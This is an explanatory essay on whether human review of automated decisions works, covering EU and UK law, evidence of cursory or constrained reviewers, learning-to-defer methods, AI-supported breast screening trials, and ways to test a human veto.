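Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a rejected applicant can't see how carefully anyone read her file.

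The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the agency could avoid explaining the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender might be unable to explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

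After this ruling, Article 22 may still cover the agency's score even if someone at the bank signs the decision. It remains unclear how much reliance on the score counts as strong. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, but that doesn't prove that lenders just copy the score.

Under the EU consumer credit directive, loan applicants can request a review whenever the lender's assessment *involves* automated processing, so the lender can't remove that right by adding a human signature.

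### 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were refusing claims after only a cursory review. Software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the company's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, but Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

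Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims and didn't deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still end up with the bill. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figures are better evidence of cursory review than a low override rate would be, since accurate software could also produce a low rate.

Even with more time, reviewers may not be free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

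### The AI Act's duty, and its new date

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so a bank can't avoid it just by adding a reviewer. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is "high-risk" even if an officer makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

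Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover most of the conditions for effective review. But neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a firm could formally comply even if its reviewers miss most errors.

Article 14 also requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan who did worse with faulty advice had all taken a course on evaluating AI output critically.

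None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into medical devices, have until 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

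*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready. It also weakens a duty that matters for reviewers, because organisations that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI now have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Commission may also limit particular requirements for AI in some products if product safety law already gives equal protection.

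### Britain's definition of a human decision

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to let a machine make significant decisions alone. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or ethnicity.

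The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add to the definition through regulations. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a more demanding standard of informed and independent review.

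British banks now have less reason to pretend that a person made a decision, because they can usually automate it openly. A token reviewer would at most let them avoid the safeguards for automated decisions, and under the Act's definition those safeguards should still apply. Banks have more reason to pretend when a decision uses health data, because they may not be allowed to automate it at all.

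### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Lawmakers who require human review assume that reviewers can do what is expected of them. In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) listed twelve common assumptions that it considers mistaken or too optimistic, and gave an example of each. The table shows five of them.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the UK's health service used, failed to detect some serious conditions, including heart attacks |
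| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score, although the decision was formally theirs |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with a simple explanation made their choice of antidepressants less accurate |
| Reviewers can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge bad cancer treatment advice from IBM's Watson |
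| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in Spain's Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |

The other seven include the beliefs that automation doesn't influence people's judgement and that reviewers have the authority to overrule it.

Most of the examples are single cases in which oversight went wrong, so they can't show how often it fails. Reviewers do sometimes catch a machine's errors, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. The EDPS would keep human review, but it wants organisations to give reviewers decent working conditions, enough time and the freedom to override without fear of punishment. It also warns against using reviewers to justify a defective system. Its paper is advice and does not interpret the law.

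### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

In a 2022 paper on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies offer little protection.

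He also argues that the policies make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that wrongly accuses many claimants of fraud. The agency would struggle to defend letting the software decide alone, but if it promises that an official will check every accusation, the purchase sounds responsible, although the software is no better. When an innocent person loses her benefits, the agency can blame the official for missing the error and the supplier can say that its product only gave advice, which leaves the official in Elish's moral crumple zone.

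Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all for the decision in question and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, given the results from Allegheny County. But the proposal doesn't depend on that claim. If human review works in some offices and fails in others, that is a good reason to test it in each one. An agency could plant errors or run a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

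The harder objection is that waiting for proof can also do harm. Officials who work without an algorithm make mistakes too, and nobody makes them prove their accuracy before they start. If an agency's current decisions are worse than the algorithm's would be, every month of testing leaves more people with the worse decisions. A small trial could shorten the wait, but some evidence takes time to collect whatever the size of the trial. For example, a court can't learn whether bail judges oversee a risk score well until the defendants' cases end.

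## Designs that use human judgement selectively

A bank can send an officer only the files on which he is likely to outperform the machine by enough to cover the cost of his time, rather than every file or none.

### The deferral rule

For each file, the bank compares what it expects to lose if the machine decides with what it expects to lose if the officer does. Let *p*<sub>M</sub> be the machine's chance of error on that file, *p*<sub>H</sub> the officer's chance of error, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. The bank should send the file to the officer when

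*p*<sub>M</sub>*L* > *p*<sub>H</sub>*L* + *c*, or in other words when *p*<sub>M</sub> > *p*<sub>H</sub> + *c*/*L*

Suppose an error costs the bank $1,000, the officer errs 20% of the time and a review costs $20. Each file he decides then costs the bank an expected $220, made up of $200 for errors and $20 for his time. The machine's expected loss on a file is higher than $220 when its chance of error is above 22%, so the bank should send him only the files above that threshold.

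Now suppose the bank has 1,000 files. The machine errs on 2% of the 800 ordinary ones and 40% of the 200 difficult ones.

| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 96 | $96,000 | $0 | $96,000 |
| Officer decides all | 200 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Officer decides the difficult files | 56 | $56,000 | $4,000 | $60,000 |

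The officer is much less accurate than the machine overall, but he still saves the bank $36,000. He decides his files without seeing the machine's answers, so he doesn't have to weigh them against his own judgement. The calculation for chest X-rays also favoured having either the AI or a radiologist decide alone in most cases.

If he has time for only 100 of the difficult files, the bank should send him the ones where *p*<sub>M</sub> exceeds *p*<sub>H</sub> by the most. These may not be the files on which the machine is least certain, because he may find some of those even harder.

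### Learning the rule from past decisions

The bank has to estimate both chances of error from past files. An older method, rejection learning, lets a model hand a case to a person for a fixed penalty, which treats the person as equally good at every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the person's loss on each case and called this *learning to defer*. They imagine a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would hand these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. The model should also hand over fewer cases from a group the doctor is biased against.

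To train such a model, the bank needs the facts of each past case, the right answer and the person's decision. The training procedure adds up the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it hands to the person. By reducing this total, the model learns to hand over cases that the person handles better.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. A lending model would then have three answers: "will repay", "won't repay" and "ask the officer". For each past case, the loss is

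*loss = −log P(right answer) − m × log P(defer)*

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and *m* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always moves probability towards the right answer, but it moves probability towards deferring only in cases that the person got right. Suppose the machine's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the officer has an 80% chance. The loss is then smallest when the model gives "defer" a probability of 44% and its own best answer 39%, so it defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method gives the most accurate rule possible. They also show how to include a cost for each review.

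A simpler method is to train one model to give answers and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare their confidence. But the first model uses some of its limited capacity on cases that the person would have handled. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on small photographs in ten categories. They drew the "expert's" answers from labels given by real people, who were right on about 95.2% of photographs. The simpler method scored 95.1% and the joint method 96.3%. With the joint method, the model answered about half of the photographs itself and was right on 99.2% of them.

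That is a gain of about one percentage point over people alone, on an easy task. Most of the experiments by Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts, and Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data, so these results show that the mathematics works, but they don't show that the methods would help a real loan officer.

### What the rule needs and how it fails

The machine's confidence has to be *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The bank also needs records of how often its officers are right on each kind of file, but it doesn't have the right answers for refused applicants (the selective labels problem). Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. This gives the bank more data, but the resulting rule suits an average officer, and skill can vary widely, as it did among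 bail judges. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites research on newer methods that try to cope with missing records and uneven workloads.

The most serious weakness is that the machine never sends its confident errors to the officer. If it accepts a forged payslip with 99% confidence, he won't see the file. In the example above, he has no chance to catch the machine's 16 errors on ordinary files. An attacker who knows the rule will try to submit files that the machine accepts with high confidence.

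The officer also sees only hard cases, but the bank may have measured his 20% error rate on a normal mix of files. If he errs on 35% of the hard ones, the rule saves $6,000 instead of $36,000, and if he errs on more than 38%, the rule loses money. Once the rule is in use, the bank also stops learning how well he decides ordinary files. It can reduce this problem by sending him a few of those at random.

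People may prefer selective review to checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four small workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases, but the workshops didn't establish whether that caught more errors.

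A deferral rule can also make decisions less fair, even if the person is fair. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for offensive tweets with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate for everyone. They measured how much more often each wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The difference was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for the moderator, but 45 for the two together under a simpler deferral method than their own. Their own method was not significantly fairer. So an organisation has to measure the fairness of the classifier and the person together.

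### Breast screening

The best evidence for selective review comes from breast screening. In many countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show cancer.

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports. The AI also helped radiologists to detect cancers in the images. The final results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), and the detection rates in the table are from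 *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement only if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement narrowly met that condition. Because the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. But radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without a higher rate of false alarms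 among healthy women.

This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but the trial couldn't separate the effect of sending examinations to one or two readers from the effect of the AI's help with detection, because the AI group had both. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination. Leaving the low-scoring ones unread would save more time but miss some cancers. In a study of past examinations, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so about one in eight scored lower. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%.

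PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women at 12 sites, suggests what screening might miss if some examinations went unread (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists read those too. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers after recalling 1,905 women. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read these examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

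The deferral rule can help a health service decide whether those 20 cancers justify the reading. Radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged as normal. If both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours per cancer found. At €100 an hour, that is €17,000 per cancer, plus the cost and worry of about 95 recalls. A health service could reasonably pay this or spend the money elsewhere.

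The German evidence is weaker than the Swedish because radiologists chose when to use the AI, although the researchers adjusted for this. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the software. The 20 cancers include only those that a reader found, so the software may have tagged other cancers as normal that readers also missed.

### Other designs and the failures they address

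| Design | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Confident machine errors | Errors too rare to turn up in a sample |
| Override rights for people with a proven record | Bad overrides | Machine errors that only other people would notice |
| Two independent judgements and a third to settle disagreements | One judge's mistakes | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Review of plans or policies | Fatigue from approving many small actions | Actions that depart from the plan |
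| Automated check first, then a person | More decisions than people can read | Errors that the check misses and a tired person approves |

In a **random audit**, the officer decides a random sample of the machine's confident cases without seeing its answers. No trial seems to have compared organisations that do this with ones that don't, so the case for it rests on statistics. If an audit of *n* files finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, so after 300 files without an error, the rate is probably below 1%. An audit could reveal that a bank's system regularly misreads the income of self-employed applicants. It would be of little use for the German mammograms, where radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. An audit of 1,000 of those examinations would have had an 88% chance of finding no cancers.

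**Earned override rights** allow only people with good records to override automated decisions. The finding that bail judges' past records partly predicted their later performance supports this design, but no study in this literature seems to have tested it. The main difficulty is collecting enough data. If 60% of a bank officer's overrides are right, the bank needs to check about 150 of them to have a good chance of showing that he is right more than half the time. The bail judges averaged about 110 overrides each in more than three years.

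A bank could instead let any officer override the machine when a document shows that its data are wrong, and restrict other overrides to officers with good records. The hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, which is some evidence that ordinary reviewers can handle data errors. Officers who can't make other overrides could still refer a file to a colleague who can.

There is better evidence for **two independent judgements**, again from breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with AI in a study of past examinations from two British centres. Pairs of human readers settled disagreements between the first reader and the AI. At one centre, they also reviewed every case that the first reader and the AI both marked for recall. The results were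 about as accurate as with two human readers, and people did 46% fewer initial readings. But the number of cases sent to the pairs rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other.

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review that pooled earlier studies, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that replacing the second reader with AI may simply move work to this final stage. They found that using AI to decide which examinations need more reading consistently halved the workload. In a larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, final-stage readings rose by 60% when AI replaced the second reader, but total reading time fell by 32%.

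The third judgement can also discard what the second one added. In the British study, the researchers knew which of the roughly 45,600 women left after exclusions were diagnosed with cancer over the next three years or so. In the AI arrangement, the pairs cancelled about 3,900 false alarms, but also about 120 correct recalls. The AI had recommended recall in 93 of the cancer cases they dismissed. It had often marked the wrong place, which gave the pairs good reason to doubt it, but in 24 cases it had marked only the right place.

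The judgements also have to be independent. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four second readers could see the first reader's marks. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 double readings, and the second reader caught it in only 20. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. This suggests that people may be too polite to their colleagues, or too trusting of them. The study had no second readers who worked without seeing the marks, so it can't show how many more cancers such readers would have caught.

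**Review of plans or policies** lets people make fewer decisions and spend longer on each. Instead of approving each refusal, a loan officer might approve a rule for refusing applicants after seeing how it would have treated last year's applicants from different groups. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for the version in which people monitor a system's results over many cases and redesign or retrain it. Users of Claude Code seem to examine plans more carefully than single commands, but no experiment seems to have tested whether reviewing plans prevents more harm.

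An automated first check can handle far more decisions than a person can. But Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its automated check missed, so adding a human reviewer after the check is hard to justify unless the reviewer has more time or better evidence than the testers had.

The evidence is better for the opposite order, in which software checks a person's decision. In the German study, the software alerted radiologists when they had cleared an examination that it rated highly suspicious. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. In Scotland, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers looked again at 1,345 examinations that the AI flagged after normal double reading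 had cleared them. The readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. In both studies, the software sent readers a short list of specific cases, and the readers could order more tests.

### How to test a veto before relying on it

To find out whether its officers' veto works, a bank should first compare officers alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same files. It can use past loans whose outcomes it knows, though it will learn little from them about wrongful refusals. One officer should judge each file with the machine's answer and another without it, so that nobody sees the same file twice.

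The Scottish study is a good model. All 10,889 women had the usual double reading while the AI ran in the background, and the researchers compared 17 ways of using it, all chosen in advance. For example, they could calculate what would have happened if the AI had replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. They estimated that their main arrangement would find 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer human readings. But they only simulated the reduction in readings, so they couldn't see how radiologists would behave if they knew that no colleague would check their work. After such a comparison, the bank still needs a live trial that assigns files at random, as MASAI assigned women.

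The bank should also plant known errors of every kind the veto is supposed to catch, such as missing zeros, forged payslips and unusual applicants, and report a catch rate for each. With 100 planted errors of one kind, it can estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points. It should include correct answers that look odd, because an officer hunting for planted errors may start overturning everything unusual.

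Before the test starts, the bank should write down which result would end the arrangement and what would replace it. MASAI's limit of a 20% rise in interval cancers was such a commitment. Without one, a manager who likes the veto can explain away almost any result.

A large harm from a veto can be detected much sooner than a small benefit. When the loan officer reviewed the decisions of a machine that was right 98% of the time, he made 10 good overrides and 49 bad ones per 1,000 files. That is a net loss of 39, give or take about 15, so the bank could stop after the first 1,000 files. With the older machine, he made 50 good overrides and 45 bad ones, a net gain of five per 1,000. Distinguishing that gain from chance would take about 15,000 files, so the bank has to decide in advance what it will do if the result is unclear.

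If the veto is mainly meant to prevent disasters, the bank needs a separate limit for them. The reviewer in the earlier example, who added 100 ordinary errors for each disaster he might stop, was worth having only if he stopped more than one disaster in ten. To test such a reviewer, the bank could plant 50 disastrous errors and end the arrangement if he catches fewer than ten, because it then couldn't be confident that he stops more than one in ten.

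A veto that passes the test can still fail later, and a good reviewer's corrections may hide the machine's decline. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors and never overturns a right answer, a fall in the machine's accuracy from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors to catch but lowers final accuracy only from 97% to 94%. The bank should therefore keep measuring the machine's answers before review, and set a limit for those too. It should also repeat the whole test when it changes the model or the documents it reads. The Scottish researchers paused updates to their mammography machines during the study because earlier work had suggested that updates could affect the AI's performance.
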